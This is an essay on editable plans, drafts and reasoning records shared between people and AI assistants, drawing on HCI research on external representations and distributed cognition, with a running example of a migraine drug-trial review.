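# Editable documents between people and AI: what research on external representations and shared workspaces predicts

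## What it means to put a document between a person and an AI

An intermediate document is a text or structured page that comes between a person's request and an AI system's result, and that both the person and the system can read and change. A person who asks for a report might first get an outline, move two headings, delete a third, and only then let the system write. Or the system might write a full draft that the two take turns correcting. Several widely used products now work this way, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

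Human-computer interaction (HCI) research has decades of theory about how people think with documents and work on them together. That theory could help us judge the new kinds of documents placed between a person and an AI. How much it helps depends on what kind of document the person is editing and what the AI receives when someone changes a line.

### A plan for reviewing migraine trials

Suppose a person asks an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, to review the clinical trials of drugs that prevent migraine. Before it searches for anything, the agent writes a plan on a page that the person can edit:

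1. Search PubMed (an index of medical papers) and ClinicalTrials.gov (a US registry of trials) for randomised trials of drugs that prevent migraine in adults.
2. Remove duplicate reports, so that each trial counts once.
3. Include only trials with at least 100 patients.
4. From each included trial, extract the drug, the dose, the number of patients and the change in monthly migraine days.
5. For each drug with three or more included trials, combine the results into one estimate.
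6. Write a two-page summary that compares the drugs and lists the included trials.

The person changes 100 to 50 in step 3 and leaves everything else alone.

A trial with 64 patients, which the first version would have excluded, now qualifies for the review. More drugs may reach the three trials that step 5 requires, so the summary may compare more drugs, some on weaker evidence. Steps 4 to 6 need no rewording, but all their results may change. The plan includes no reason for the 100, and the person gave none for the 50. They may care about an older drug that researchers have tested only in small trials, or they may have just found 100 too strict.

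### Drafts, plans and records of reasoning

An intermediate document is a draft of the final product, a plan or specification from which the system makes the product, or a written record of reasoning. The same edit has a different effect in each kind of document.

A draft is an early version of the final product. In the migraine review, it would be the half-written two-page summary. The person's edits change the product directly, so if they correct the name of a drug, the correction stays in the final summary even if the system does nothing more. If the summary arrived as a chat reply, the person could usually respond to it but not edit it. Each round of revision would then add another copy to the conversation, and the person would have to remember which copy to use.

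The summary could also arrive as a finished file. Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) announced that Claude could produce ready-to-use spreadsheets, documents, presentations and PDFs, where people had previously received mostly text responses. A person can open such a file in a word processor and rewrite all of it, but Claude doesn't receive the changes unless the person uploads the file again. A draft and a file may contain the same words, but they differ in whether the system receives the person's edits.

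A plan affects the finished work less directly than a draft does, because the 50 in step 3 reaches the summary only if the agent acts on it. An edit to a plan can change far more than an edit to a draft, but it is less certain to change anything. Mistakes in a plan matter more when the task is long. *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Stanford Digital Economy Lab study of coding tasks in which agents consumed roughly 1,000 times more tokens (the units of text for which AI companies charge) than simple chat reasoning did. Fixing step 3 before a run like that takes a few seconds, while fixing the finished summary may mean paying for much of the run again.

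Chat replies can also include plans. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking, a ChatGPT model released on March 5, 2026, can show an upfront plan so that the person can redirect the model mid-response. An editable plan lets the person change the wording of the steps directly. A plan saved as a finished file resembles the protocol that medical researchers publish before they carry out a review. Readers can check the review against the protocol afterwards, but changing the protocol then would not change the review.

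The record of reasoning is the system's written account of how it got to its current point. For the migraine review, it might note that the agent left out one trial because it had only 64 patients, and that two papers described the same trial. Changing "64" to "164" in the record does not bring the trial into the review, unless the agent is still working and takes the record as input for its next step. The more obvious use of the record is to read it and find where the work went wrong.

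The person can also ask in chat afterwards why a trial is missing, but the model composes its explanation when asked, and that explanation may have little to do with what happened an hour earlier. A record that the agent writes as it works at least dates from the work, though that alone does not make it faithful to the process that produced the answer. The finished-file version of this record is a log, which organisations often lock against editing because they want it as evidence.

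The figure 100 could appear in a plan, a draft and a record. In the plan, it is an instruction. In the draft, "this review covers trials with at least 100 patients" is a claim about the review, and changing the figure to 50 makes the claim false until somebody selects the trials again. In the record, "left out all trials with fewer than 100 patients" reports something that has already happened. Real pages often mix these functions. The headings of an outline, for instance, are instructions to the system and also remain in the final text. A person editing a long page may not notice that the same edit can change an instruction in one paragraph and make a statement false in the next.

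### What the model receives

ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that continue text. Developers train a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A two-page summary takes somewhat more than a thousand rounds.

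The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output: the developer's instructions, the earlier messages, any documents, and whatever the model has written so far. It has a maximum size, which some users reach. *ChatGPT*, OpenAI's index of help pages, lists an article for users who see the notice "Context window full". Training gives a model a good deal of general knowledge about migraine and clinical trials, but the context is its only source of information about this particular person and this particular review.

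An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as search or a code editor. The model itself only produces text. When it writes a search request in an agreed format, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model continues from there. The migraine review might take hundreds of these cycles.

The model receives a plan or a draft as text placed in its context, though charts and screenshots can go in as images. Where the person sees a page with a heading, six numbered steps and perhaps the old figure crossed out in red, the model gets a string of tokens assembled by software. The software might send the whole plan after every edit, wait until the person next writes a message, or send only step 3. It might add a note that the person changed 100 to 50, or it might send the new version with no sign of a change,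 in which case a 50 that the person insisted on looks the same as a 50 that the model wrote. If the model wrote the plan earlier in the same conversation, the old version with its 100 may still be in the context alongside the new one. If the software never sends the edit, the edit can't affect what the model writes.

This makes the phrase "both can read and change" less precise than it sounds. The person changes the page by typing on it, while the model produces either a new text or an editing command, which the software then applies. Even once the 50 is in the model's context, the model may not use it in what it writes next.

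### From Canvas to Pages

On October 3, 2024, OpenAI added an editable page called canvas to ChatGPT. OpenAI explained in *Introducing canvas* (2024) that chat suits many tasks but is "limited when you want to work on projects that require editing and revisions". Canvas opened in a separate window, where people could type directly into the text or code, highlight a passage to show ChatGPT what to work on, and go back to earlier versions. OpenAI had trained the model behind it, GPT-4o, to open a canvas and edit in it.

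On May 28, 2026, OpenAI removed canvas from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking. Writing and code moved into blocks inside the chat, according to the release notes, and paying users could keep canvas for a limited time by choosing older models. The loss of the side panel upset some users, though The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* covered it in a few sentences.

People can still edit the drafts in writing blocks, so a writing block is also an intermediate document by the definition above, but it sits inside the conversation instead of in a separate workspace. In *Canvas again*, a feature request on OpenAI's community forum, a user who writes screenplays described how they had used canvas. They might consider five solutions to a structural problem in the chat, but only the one they chose went into the canvas, which in their words "preserved canon". With blocks,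 the discussion and the text are mixed together again. A block scrolls out of sight as the conversation continues, and reproducing it in full after every revision leaves several competing versions. The user admitted that canvas had faults, notably that ChatGPT would sometimes edit the document when they were only discussing a possible change. They also wanted the workspace to be independent of any one model, so that it would still be available after a model was retired.

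That is one person's account, and the person wanted the feature back. Still, it describes a single place for the current version, which a chat does not provide and a file provides only if the person keeps it up to date. OpenAI replied without giving a timeline for a successor.

Anthropic's release came first that September. *Anthropic's Claude can now create editable documents for you* (Moon, 2026) reported on September 16 that Pro and Max subscribers would get the new documents before other users. According to Nolan, Claude Docs lets several colleagues work on one document in real time while Claude drafts sections and comments alongside them. Anthropic launched it as a beta the same day it merged its chatbot with Cowork, its product for handing over longer tasks. *Anthropic To Fold Claude AI Features into One Interface, Launches Document Tools* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the merger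 followed complaints from users tired of having to pick the right tool for each job.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Space, its successor to canvas, on September 29, 2026. *DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, 2026), a summary of that day's developer conference, presents ChatGPT as "a shared surface where humans and agents can collaborate". The main component of Space is Pages. *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page as an editable document that can hold text, images, charts, tables and interactive tools. A person can turn an existing conversation into a page, edit it by hand, ask ChatGPT to rewrite a section, or invite teammates to make changes at the same time, each working with their own ChatGPT. People can also use comments in the margin to request a specific edit or assign work to ChatGPT or to a Dot, one of OpenAI's always-on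 agents.

杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 推出 ChatGPT 资料空间等 AI 协同工具* that when a person asks for a page, ChatGPT asks clarifying questions and then drafts the page while they watch. In *Vibe Check*, a hands-on review written in Space, Shipper (2026) found that the agent, called a Dot, can do anything in a document that its user can. OpenAI first offered Space on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. *ChatGPT Space Expands to Plus* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that by December 1 the company was extending Space to the cheaper Plus plan.

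Coding tools have similar pages. Cursor announced on October 16, 2026, in *Cloud Agent Canvases and Environment Improvements*, that its cloud agents can build interactive canvases, which people can share with their team through a link. Amazon is following with Quick Docs, which is due in December 2026, according to Chen's *Amazon's AI workspace launches docs, sheets and slides apps* (2026).

When OpenAI launched Canvas, it let one person and one model work on a text together. A page in Space can have several people on it, each with their own assistant, plus agents that keep working after everyone has closed the window. If one colleague changes 100 to 50 in the migraine plan, another colleague's ChatGPT may be the next to act on that change.

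### Colleagues, checklists and language models

The companies say these pages give users control. "You control the project in canvas", OpenAI told users in 2024, and Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* promises that "You keep the final say". Announcements and early reviews are good evidence of what people can do on a page, but weak evidence that an edit has the effect the person wanted, or that people notice a plan's flaws when they have the chance to fix them.

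HCI researchers have long studied similar questions, but they built most of their theory on people working with other people or with passive tools such as maps, notebooks and checklists. A colleague who came across the 50 in step 3 could find out who had put it there, might ask why, and would probably remember the answer the following week. A paper checklist would only store the 50. A language model can act on the number and rewrite the rest of the page to match it. Yet it works from whatever text the software has put in its context, and it is not obvious that it understands "at least 50 patients" as the person who typed it does. It is therefore unclear which findings about colleagues and checklists carry over to language models.

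## How external representations help people think

An external representation is information held in the world, such as in a list, a diagram or a page of text, while an internal representation is held in a person's mind or a model's internal activity. The migraine plan on the screen is external, and the person's memory of why they wanted the review to include smaller trials is internal.

*Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* (Zhang and Norman, 1994) treats rules and constraints built into the physical arrangement of objects as external representations, along with marks on a page. An abacus holds a number in the positions of its beads. Its rods also hold information, because they keep each bead in its column so that the user doesn't have to remember where it belongs. Software can impose similar constraints on a screen. For example, a form can accept only one number for the minimum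 trial size, a rule that a blank page lacks.

How people write information down can change how hard it is to use. Most people can multiply 73 by 27 with a pencil but would struggle with LXXIII times XXVII, although the numbers are the same. If the same is true of plans and drafts, two documents with the same content could differ a lot in how much they help the person editing them.

### Same information, different effort

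Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguished the information a representation contains from how easily someone can use it. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader could infer all the information in either one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, every inference that is quick and easy from one is quick and easy from the other.

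Larkin and Simon's simplest example is a physics problem with three pulleys, two weights and some ropes. The task is to find how heavy the second weight must be to balance the first, and the answer is five times as heavy. They modelled a solver that had four rules from physics and needed seven steps, and they gave it the same facts in two forms. In sentence form, the facts were in a list, which the solver searched until it found the ones it needed. In diagram form, each fact had a location, and the solver could use everything at its current location or move to a neighbouring one.

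The solver checked 138 items when it used the list, but with the diagram it never had to consider more than two neighbouring locations, and its few possible wrong turns failed immediately. The two steps that depended on something being absent accounted for 56 of the 138 checks. For example, to conclude that one rope carries a whole weight, the solver must confirm that no other rope holds it, which requires reading every item in the list.

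In Larkin and Simon's second example, a geometry problem, the difficulty was recognising the parts of the figure. The task is to prove that two triangles are congruent, but the text describes only the lines that form them. Their program started with 15 facts and had to add 78 more about points, segments, angles and triangles that a person would see at a glance in a drawing. The proof then added only 10.

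These figures come from models that search in a deliberately simple way. Larkin and Simon didn't time anyone, though they observed that everyone they gave the pulley problem to drew a sketch on paper. They also assumed that people pick out the angles and triangles by eye with almost no effort. Scaife and Rogers (1996), in *External cognition*, questioned that assumption. Drawing on earlier work by Koedinger and Anderson, they pointed out that reading a diagram may seem easier only because people have had more practice at it, and that novice physicists don't draw the same conclusions from a diagram as experts do. Larkin and Simon had already conceded that students who don't know how to reason from physics diagrams will find them largely useless.

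Scaife and Rogers proposed three properties to explain why external representations help. Computational offloading is the extent to which a representation reduces the mental effort of solving a problem, compared with another representation of the same information. The pulley diagram does this by removing most of the search. Re-representation is the way a different form with the same underlying structure makes a problem easier or harder, as with Roman and Arabic numerals. Graphical constraining is the way the parts of a picture limit what a reader can infer from it. Someone who draws "all A are B" as a circle inside a larger circle cannot leave part of A outside B, so the drawing rules out a mistake that a reader of the sentence might make.

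Adding a picture does not guarantee these benefits. Scaife and Rogers discuss experiments in which Bauer and Johnson-Laird gave people logic puzzles with several alternatives to keep track of. Diagrams made of arbitrary icons didn't help. When the experimenters drew the puzzles as an electrical circuit or a jigsaw with missing pieces, people solved them faster and more accurately than from sentences. Scaife and Rogers suspect that the circuit and the jigsaw turned the puzzle into a different, simpler task.

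### Rules in the head and rules in the cups

Zhang and Norman tested people directly, using versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving objects of different sizes between three places. Their basic version has three rules:

1. Move only one object at a time.
2. Move an object only to a place where it will be the largest.
3. Move an object only if it is the largest in its current place.

In their second experiment, 18 undergraduates each solved three versions of the puzzle in random order, all presented as a story about a waitress. With oranges on plates, the students had to memorise all three rules. With plastic rings on poles, which the story called donuts, the largest ring in a stack was always on top and had to come off first, so the experimenters never mentioned rule 3. With stacked cups full of coffee, rule 2 was unnecessary too, because putting a smaller cup on a larger one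 would spill the coffee. Before each game, the students had to recite the memorised rules twice without a mistake.

Students took less time and made fewer moves and errors when more of the rules were built into the objects. The coffee version was significantly easier than the oranges version on all three measures. The differences between neighbouring versions were less clear. The rings version was significantly easier than the oranges version only on errors, and the coffee and rings versions did not differ significantly on any measure.

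Every error broke a memorised rule. Students could not break the rule about the rings, because nobody can lift a ring out from under another one. They could have put a small coffee cup on a large one and made a mess, but none did. Zhang and Norman acknowledge that the coffee rule depended on the students knowing how a waitress should behave. It was therefore part of the setup only for people who already had that knowledge.

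They offer two explanations for why the coffee version was easier. A player can check a built-in rule by looking, while checking a memorised rule takes up working memory needed for planning. Students may also have picked up a good strategy from the cups, which is to get the smallest object into its final place first. They did so in 16 of the 18 coffee games, compared with 11 of 18 with oranges and 10 of 18 with rings. Few students could state the built-in rules afterwards, although they had followed them throughout.

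The other experiments complicate this result. In the first pair, two groups of 24 students played games with between one and four rules. One group memorised all the rules, while the other memorised only rule 1 because the rest were built into the objects. The second group made no errors, but their games still got harder with more rules, even after Zhang and Norman adjusted for the longer solutions. People don't have to remember a built-in rule, but it still removes moves they could have used.

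In the last experiment, 36 students solved versions in which size, position or colour showed the order of the objects. Colours have no natural order, so the students had to memorise that red came before green and green before yellow. Zhang and Norman expected students to do worse with colour than with size, but the difference was not significant, perhaps because an order of three colours is easy to remember. Students were faster and made fewer errors with position than with either size or colour. Putting information on the page instead of keeping it in memory seems to help when there is a lot of it, and where it goes on the page also matters.

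### Why people move things around

The students in these experiments had to move the objects to solve the puzzle. Kirsh (2010), in *Thinking with external representations*, asks why people also rearrange things when they don't have to. Someone working alone on a written problem has no source of new information, so in principle they could sit still and think. Instead they underline, point, mutter, sketch and move bits of paper around.

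External representations help partly because some operations are easier to do in the world than in the head. Tetris players sometimes turn a piece on the screen to see whether it fits, because the game turns it slightly faster than they can imagine it turning. Inexperienced cooks line up ingredients in the order they will need them. Kirsh also thinks that people can do some things outside their heads that they couldn't do inside them. Nobody can assemble twenty jigsaw pieces in their imagination and then test a twenty-first, but people can do this on a table, where twenty joined pieces are as stable as ten. People can also put two statements from distant parts of an argument side by side, which makes a relation between them easier to see.

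Editing a plan can help a person think, which is a reason to make it editable even when the edits don't give the agent better instructions. A person who drags step 5 up next to step 3 to compare their numbers, then drags it back, has left the plan unchanged but may understand it better. A read-only plan can serve as a memory aid but doesn't allow this. Kirsh points out that rearranging things destroys the previous arrangement unless somebody has kept a record, which is a good argument for version history.

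Kirsh also contrasts physical models with descriptions. A physical model must be consistent, because two contradictory parts could not both exist in it, whereas a description can contradict itself. An architect could easily write a brief that requires one wall to be both three and four metres long, but couldn't build a cardboard model of it.

### The migraine plan in three forms

Together, these findings suggest that an intermediate document should help a person most when its form makes two things visible: how the parts depend on each other, and when something breaks a rule. Ordinary prose does both weakly. Suppose the agent had written the migraine plan as a paragraph, with these two sentences in the middle:

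> Include only trials with at least 100 patients, and extract the drug, the dose and the results from each. For any drug with three or more trials, combine the results into one estimate, which should be fairly reliable because no trial in the review will have fewer than 100 patients.

The person changes the first 100 to 50 and moves on. The paragraph now contradicts itself, but it reads as smoothly as before. To be sure that no other sentence limits the size of the trials, the person would have to read the whole plan, as Larkin and Simon's solver had to read the whole list to rule out another rope.

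The numbered checklist from the start of the review is better because each step has its own line, the order is obvious, and the 100 appears only once. But the checklist doesn't show that step 5 depends on step 3, so the person has to work out that a lower minimum could bring more drugs into the summary. It doesn't prevent contradictions either. A colleague could add a seventh step that excludes trials with fewer than 100 patients, and the list would still look tidy.

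A table can show the dependencies directly:

| Step | Works on | Rule | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov | Randomised trials of preventive drugs in adults | Reports |
| 2. Remove duplicates | Reports from step 1 | Count each trial once | Trials |
| 3. Select | Trials from step 2 | At least 100 patients | Included trials |
| 4. Extract | Included trials from step 3 | Drug, dose, patients, change in monthly migraine days | Trial data |
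| 5. Combine | Trial data from step 4 | Three or more trials per drug | Estimates |
| 6. Write | Estimates from step 5, included trials from step 3 | Two pages, with a list of trials | Summary |

The person can follow the second column down from step 3 and see that everything below it depends on the selection. If someone adds another limit on trial size, it goes in the third column and is fairly easy to spot. The table still can't stop anyone from adding it, so it resembles the coffee more than the rings, because it works only for people who understand the convention and choose to follow it. To enforce the rule as the rings on poles do, the software would need a single field for the minimum size and would have to reject a second value. Formats that enforce such rules also make some edits harder.

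A study of prescriptions is a close parallel to editing a research plan, though nobody in these experiments edited one. In *The Power of Representation*, Norman describes a prescription that the psychologist Ruth Day studied, for an 81-year-old man who had had a mild stroke. It listed six drugs with instructions such as "1 tablet 3 times a day", and he had trouble remembering which pills to take and which he had already taken. Day asked people which pills they should take at lunchtime, and how many they should pack if they were going out in the afternoon and returning at breakfast. People answered more easily and accurately when she rearranged the prescription as a table with a row for each drug and a column for each time of day. To answer the lunchtime question, they could look down one column of the table instead of reading and interpreting every line of the list.

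The table of the migraine plan also has no place for reasons, so it omits the sentence about reliability, which explained the minimum of 100 patients. Norman warns that people tend to forget, or give little weight to, whatever a representation omits. A person who sees only "at least 100 patients" in a cell has less information for deciding whether 50 would be enough. For a plan with six steps, the choice of form may not make much difference, since six lines take little time to read. The theory predicts larger benefits for longer documents.

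### TreeWriter

*TreeWriter* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an editor for long documents that should show such a benefit if there is one. The editor arranges a document as a tree of cards. Cards near the top outline or summarize the cards below them, and the cards at the ends of the branches usually hold the finished prose. On each card, people can keep private notes and outlines separate from the text meant for the final version. A second view joins all the finished text into one continuous document. People can therefore move between a plan in the upper cards and a draft in the lower ones.

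An AI assistant works on the same tree. It can load a card, search for a keyword, and suggest a new title, new text or a new card. Buttons split a long card into sections or rewrite a card as an outline of the cards below it. Before any change takes effect, the person sees the old text next to the proposed changes and can accept or edit them.

Twelve students used both TreeWriter and Google Docs with Google's Gemini assistant, in sessions of about two and a half hours. With each tool they made six changes to an article of about 4,000 words and wrote an essay of about 800 words. They then rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7. TreeWriter had the higher average on all seven statements about editing the article:

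| Statement about editing | TreeWriter | Google Docs with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| The AI features were helpful | 6.33 | 4.83 |
| Breaking up a long section was easy | 6.08 | 4.42 |
| I felt in control of the edits | 5.00 | 3.75 |
| Creating a summary was easy | 6.33 | 5.83 |
| Expanding an outline was easy | 6.17 | 5.33 |
| Carrying a change through a section was easy | 5.50 | 4.58 |
| I could get an overview of the structure | 5.92 | 5.17 |

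The theory is most directly about the overview and carrying a change through a section, and the averages differ in the direction it predicts. But none of these seven differences remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Differences in three other ratings did, all connected with creative writing: exploring initial ideas, creativity and keeping track of ideas. Mental demand, which computational offloading should reduce, did not differ significantly.

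The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the tree. TreeWriter ran on OpenAI's models, so the students were comparing two AI assistants as well as two layouts. The researchers had also written outlines for the article and used a language model to expand them into prose. The TreeWriter version included both, while the Google Docs version had only the prose. The two documents were therefore not informationally equivalent by Larkin and Simon's standard, and we can't tell from the ratings how much of the difference came from the form. The ratings also don't measure whether the students made fewer mistakes with the tree.

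The students' comments fit the theory better than the statistics do. One liked managing a large document without constant scrolling, and another found that the cards let them control how far a change should reach. One of them also complained that the tree was too complicated for a short text and needed too much clicking. But with both tools, the students often left the navigation to the assistant. One told it to start from the top of the tree and find the right place for an edit, which it did. That student may have gained little from seeing the structure.

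Eight researchers later used TreeWriter for two months to write a 25,000-word review paper and two shorter grant proposals. They gave their highest rating, 6.5 out of 7, to the way the tree helped them divide work among the team. One said that writing a summary on an upper card and then the text below it led to repetition. Repetition allowed the paragraph about migraine trials to contradict itself. If someone changed the minimum from 100 to 50 further down the tree, an upper card could still hold the old number until a person noticed, pressed the button that rewrites the outline, or asked the assistant to check. The tree makes it easier to see which parts belong together, but it does not show when they contradict each other.

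TreeWriter is therefore encouraging but weak evidence for the prediction. A better test would give people the same content and the same assistant in both forms, plant a contradiction in the content, and measure how often they found it.

### The reader's gain and the writer's

Zhang and Norman measured students solving puzzles, and Day measured people reading prescriptions, but neither measured what the maker of the representation gained from it. Zhang and colleagues asked the eight researchers who wrote with TreeWriter to rate the statement that summaries on upper cards helped them keep an overview of their document, and the average rating was 5.88 out of 7. Those ratings come from human writers, so they don't show whether an AI system gains anything from an outline it writes. Day's example shows that writer and reader can have different needs even when both are human. The list of drugs suited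 the doctor who wrote it, because doctors think about one drug at a time.

A representation that makes a problem easier for people can make it harder for a computer. Norman describes a game in which two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. People find this hard, but if the numbers are arranged in a three-by-three grid so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, the game becomes noughts and crosses and the right move is easy to see. Norman points out that for a conventional computer program, the arithmetic is easier than finding straight lines on a grid.

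A language model differs from both people and that kind of program. When it receives the migraine plan's table as text, it gets the rows one after another, with marks between the cells. It may handle tables well because its training included many of them, but how quickly people look down a column is not evidence of whether it does. Zhang and colleagues suggest that trees help language models as well as people, and they cite earlier work in which a hierarchy helped models with long texts. Their study did not compare the assistant's work with and without the tree.

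One case in which the writer clearly gains is when people make representations for themselves. Kirsh points out that someone sketching a triangle has to decide how tall it is and whether its sides are equal, and that these decisions help them understand the problem. When an agent drafts the plan, the person doesn't have to decide on a minimum trial size, because the agent has already set it at 100. They can still question that number and change it to 50. Experiments on human readers can't show whether writing down the 100 helped the agent in the way that drawing a triangle helps a person.

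## Distributed cognition: people and documents as one working system

Zhang and Norman's students each worked alone on one puzzle, but the migraine review involves a person, an agent, a plan, two trial databases and perhaps a colleague. The quality of the summary depends on the information that passes between them. Distributed cognition is the view that researchers can study thinking as a process spread over people, tools and documents. It is largely the work of Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist who studied navigators on US Navy ships and then airline pilots.

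Psychologists usually study one mind at a time and have to infer what is going on inside it. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins applied the psychologist's questions to a whole airliner cockpit, asking what information it holds, in what form, and how that information changes as it moves around. An observer can see much of this directly, because dials, cards and conversations are in plain view, unlike a pilot's memory.

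### From a fuel gauge to the shape of a wing

Airliners have wings suited to fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew must extend panels called slats and flaps, which change the wing's shape. Each setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the plane's weight. The crew can't extend everything early, because the air would put too much load on the panels. They have to make each change near the right speed while busy with many other tasks.

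Crews of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 prepare for landing 25 to 30 minutes ahead, while they are less busy. One pilot flies and the other does most of the preparation. In Hutchins's example, a gauge shows that the plane weighs 121,600 pounds. The second pilot takes a booklet with a card for about every 2,000 pounds and opens it at 122,000. The card lists minimum speeds of 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out, and 152 with the flaps also at 15 degrees, as well as a landing speed of 128. A pilot who picks the card for the right weight gets the right speeds without calculating anything.

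The second pilot puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. The flying pilot repeats them, and each pilot slides four small markers, called speed bugs, around the edge of their own airspeed dial to mark those speeds. Ten to fifteen minutes later, the plane begins to slow down. As the needle nears the marker at 227, the flying pilot calls out the name of the next wing setting, and the second pilot moves a handle to the matching label to change the wing's shape.

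By then the information has been a number on a gauge, a page in a booklet, spoken words, positions on two dials, another spoken word and the position of a handle. These forms have different strengths. The booklet page stays valid for the life of the plane. Speech lasts only a second, but it reaches a pilot who is looking elsewhere. The markers on the dials last for one approach and stay in place if the pilots are interrupted. Hutchins writes that "the memory of the cockpit is not made primarily of pilot memory", though the pilots may well remember the speeds too.

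Hutchins thinks that speed bugs, the markers on an airspeed dial, give the pilot a different task and do nothing for the pilot's memory, although people often call them memory aids. Without them, a pilot has to remember a speed, read the dial and compare the two numbers. The markers let the pilot look at how close the needle is to a marker instead, which is easier. Pilots also use the width of the orange marker that shows the target speed on the final approach. Its base covers about ten knots, so if the needle points at any part of it, the plane is within about five knots of the target. No designer planned this use, and an engineer told Hutchins that the specifications for the equivalent marker on the Boeing 757 and 767 don't give a width for the base.

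Hutchins based his account on airline manuals and more than 100 flights he observed from the cockpit, and he calls it somewhat stylised. It is good evidence of how crews use the speeds marked on the gauge to configure the wing, but he did not measure how many mistakes the markers prevent.

### How a ship's crew catches mistakes

The navigators also passed numbers along a chain. Near land, a team of about five people had to plot the ship's position every few minutes. Blomberg summarises the routine in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* Two crew members look at landmarks through telescopic sights and read each one's direction, called a bearing, as a three-digit number. They report the numbers by telephone to a recorder, who writes them in a log. The plotter, standing beside the recorder, turns the numbers back into directions and draws them on the chart as lines that cross at the ship's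 position.

Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, watched and recorded teams doing this on several ships. The teams made surprisingly many errors but found and corrected virtually all of them before the results left the team. The paper gives no rates, and "virtually all" can't include errors that both the crew and the observers missed.

They suggest that to catch an error, a person needs access to it or to some sign of it, enough knowledge to expect something different, attention to spare, and a perspective from which the error stands out. Members of navigation teams have the necessary knowledge partly by accident. They start by taking bearings and move on to recording and then plotting as they gain experience, which is the same order in which the data moves through the team. A plotter who receives an odd bearing has therefore already worked at taking bearings.

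People have access to each other's work when they work where others can see and hear them. Many of the errors were noticed because someone was watching a job that wasn't theirs. Shared training also helps. Hutchins notes that airline pilots learn the same procedures, so either pilot can look at the posted card and know where the markers on both dials should be.

The people taking the bearings may treat 135 as three digits to read out, but the plotter has to treat it as a direction, and a wrong direction can look absurd on a chart. Two lines would be enough to fix the position, but the plotter always draws three. If all three are accurate, they form a small triangle, and an error in any of them makes the triangle bigger.

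Explaining a mistake takes more than noticing it. In one case, a ship was directly west of its harbour at noon, and a novice had to work out how far west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. He marked the point four hours' sailing from the harbour. A more experienced quartermaster pointed out that the ship couldn't sail out to that point and still return in time. If it was already an hour out, it could sail west for another hour and a half, which would leave two and a half hours for the return. To explain this usefully, the quartermaster had to realise that the novice had solved an easier problem about distance, and knowing how novices think helped.

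Some ships also had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watched the work without doing any of it. An evaluator can give full attention to errors, but often finds them much later than someone checking each step would. The team also loses a person who could have shared the work. Someone who reviews an agent's finished summary is in a similar position, and may not have the evaluator's experience.

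### Watching the work before designing for it

In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) proposed the theory as a new foundation for HCI. Their first principle is that the boundaries of a cognitive process depend on which parts work together, wherever those parts are. Their second is that the process can include handling objects and talking to people, as well as thinking in the head. Cognition can therefore be spread across a group, between people and objects, and over time, when the product of one task changes a later one. The migraine plan could involve all three if two colleagues agree on a minimum of 50 and write it down for an agent to use that night.

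The main consequence for designers is that they should study how people work before replacing their tools. Hollan and colleagues give the example of manufacturers replacing round airspeed dials with digital tapes. Pilots rarely thought of their speed as a number. They used the needle's position among the markers, and the tapes lacked the features that made this possible. Boeing eventually put a copy of the old dial on the screen of its 737-700. Pilots also had habits that were even harder to guess, such as routinely leaving the weather radar on its test pattern to remind themselves that a fuel transfer was under way.

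An AI plan could remove something useful in the same way. Suppose a research group keeps a spreadsheet of rejected trials, and a colleague who occasionally glances at it spots one that the group should have included. If a plan replaces the spreadsheet and contains only the rule for rejecting trials, the colleague can no longer spot such mistakes there. Probably nobody would have listed this check as one of the spreadsheet's functions.

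Hollan and colleagues also wanted documents to show their own history. In earlier work, Hollan and others modified text editors so that the scroll bar showed who had edited each section. They also recorded who had read each section and for how long. Similar marks on the migraine plan could show that one person had changed step 3 and that nobody had looked at step 5.

### Two predictions for AI documents

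The speed bugs suggest that moving work into a document changes a person's job as well as reducing it. Someone who selects trials by hand reads each report before deciding whether to include it, while someone who edits the plan decides on a rule before seeing any trials. The person editing the plan has much less to read but must foresee the rule's effects, and experience judging individual trials may not have prepared them for that. Deciding early has advantages, as it does for the pilots, but the pilots already know that the card has the speeds they will need. The person who sets the minimum at 50 patients doesn't yet know how many good trials had 48.

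The evidence from the ships suggests that people catch errors only where their knowledge overlaps with what the document contains. Suppose a minimum of 100 would exclude every trial of one older drug. The number is in the plan, so a migraine specialist could object to it, but a newcomer would have no reason to. Suppose the agent later copies a change in weekly migraine days from one paper but enters it as a change in monthly days. The specialist can't find this error in the plan, which has no results, and in the summary the drug may just look less effective than it is. A record listing each figure beside the sentence it came from would give the specialist a much better chance of catching it.

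This overlap takes time to build. The plotters understood bearings because they had spent part of their careers taking them. If agents take over the searching and extracting, people who start out by reviewing plans may never do the steps they are supposed to check. This follows from Seifert and Hutchins's explanation of why the plotters were good at checking bearings, though they didn't study a case like this one.

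The plotter's triangle suggests a partial solution, because it reveals an error even to someone who doesn't know which bearing is wrong. Software could have the model extract every figure twice and mark the ones that differ. This check would be weaker than the triangle, because the three bearings come from three landmarks, while two runs of the same model may misread a table in the same way.

### Planning, delegating and reviewing

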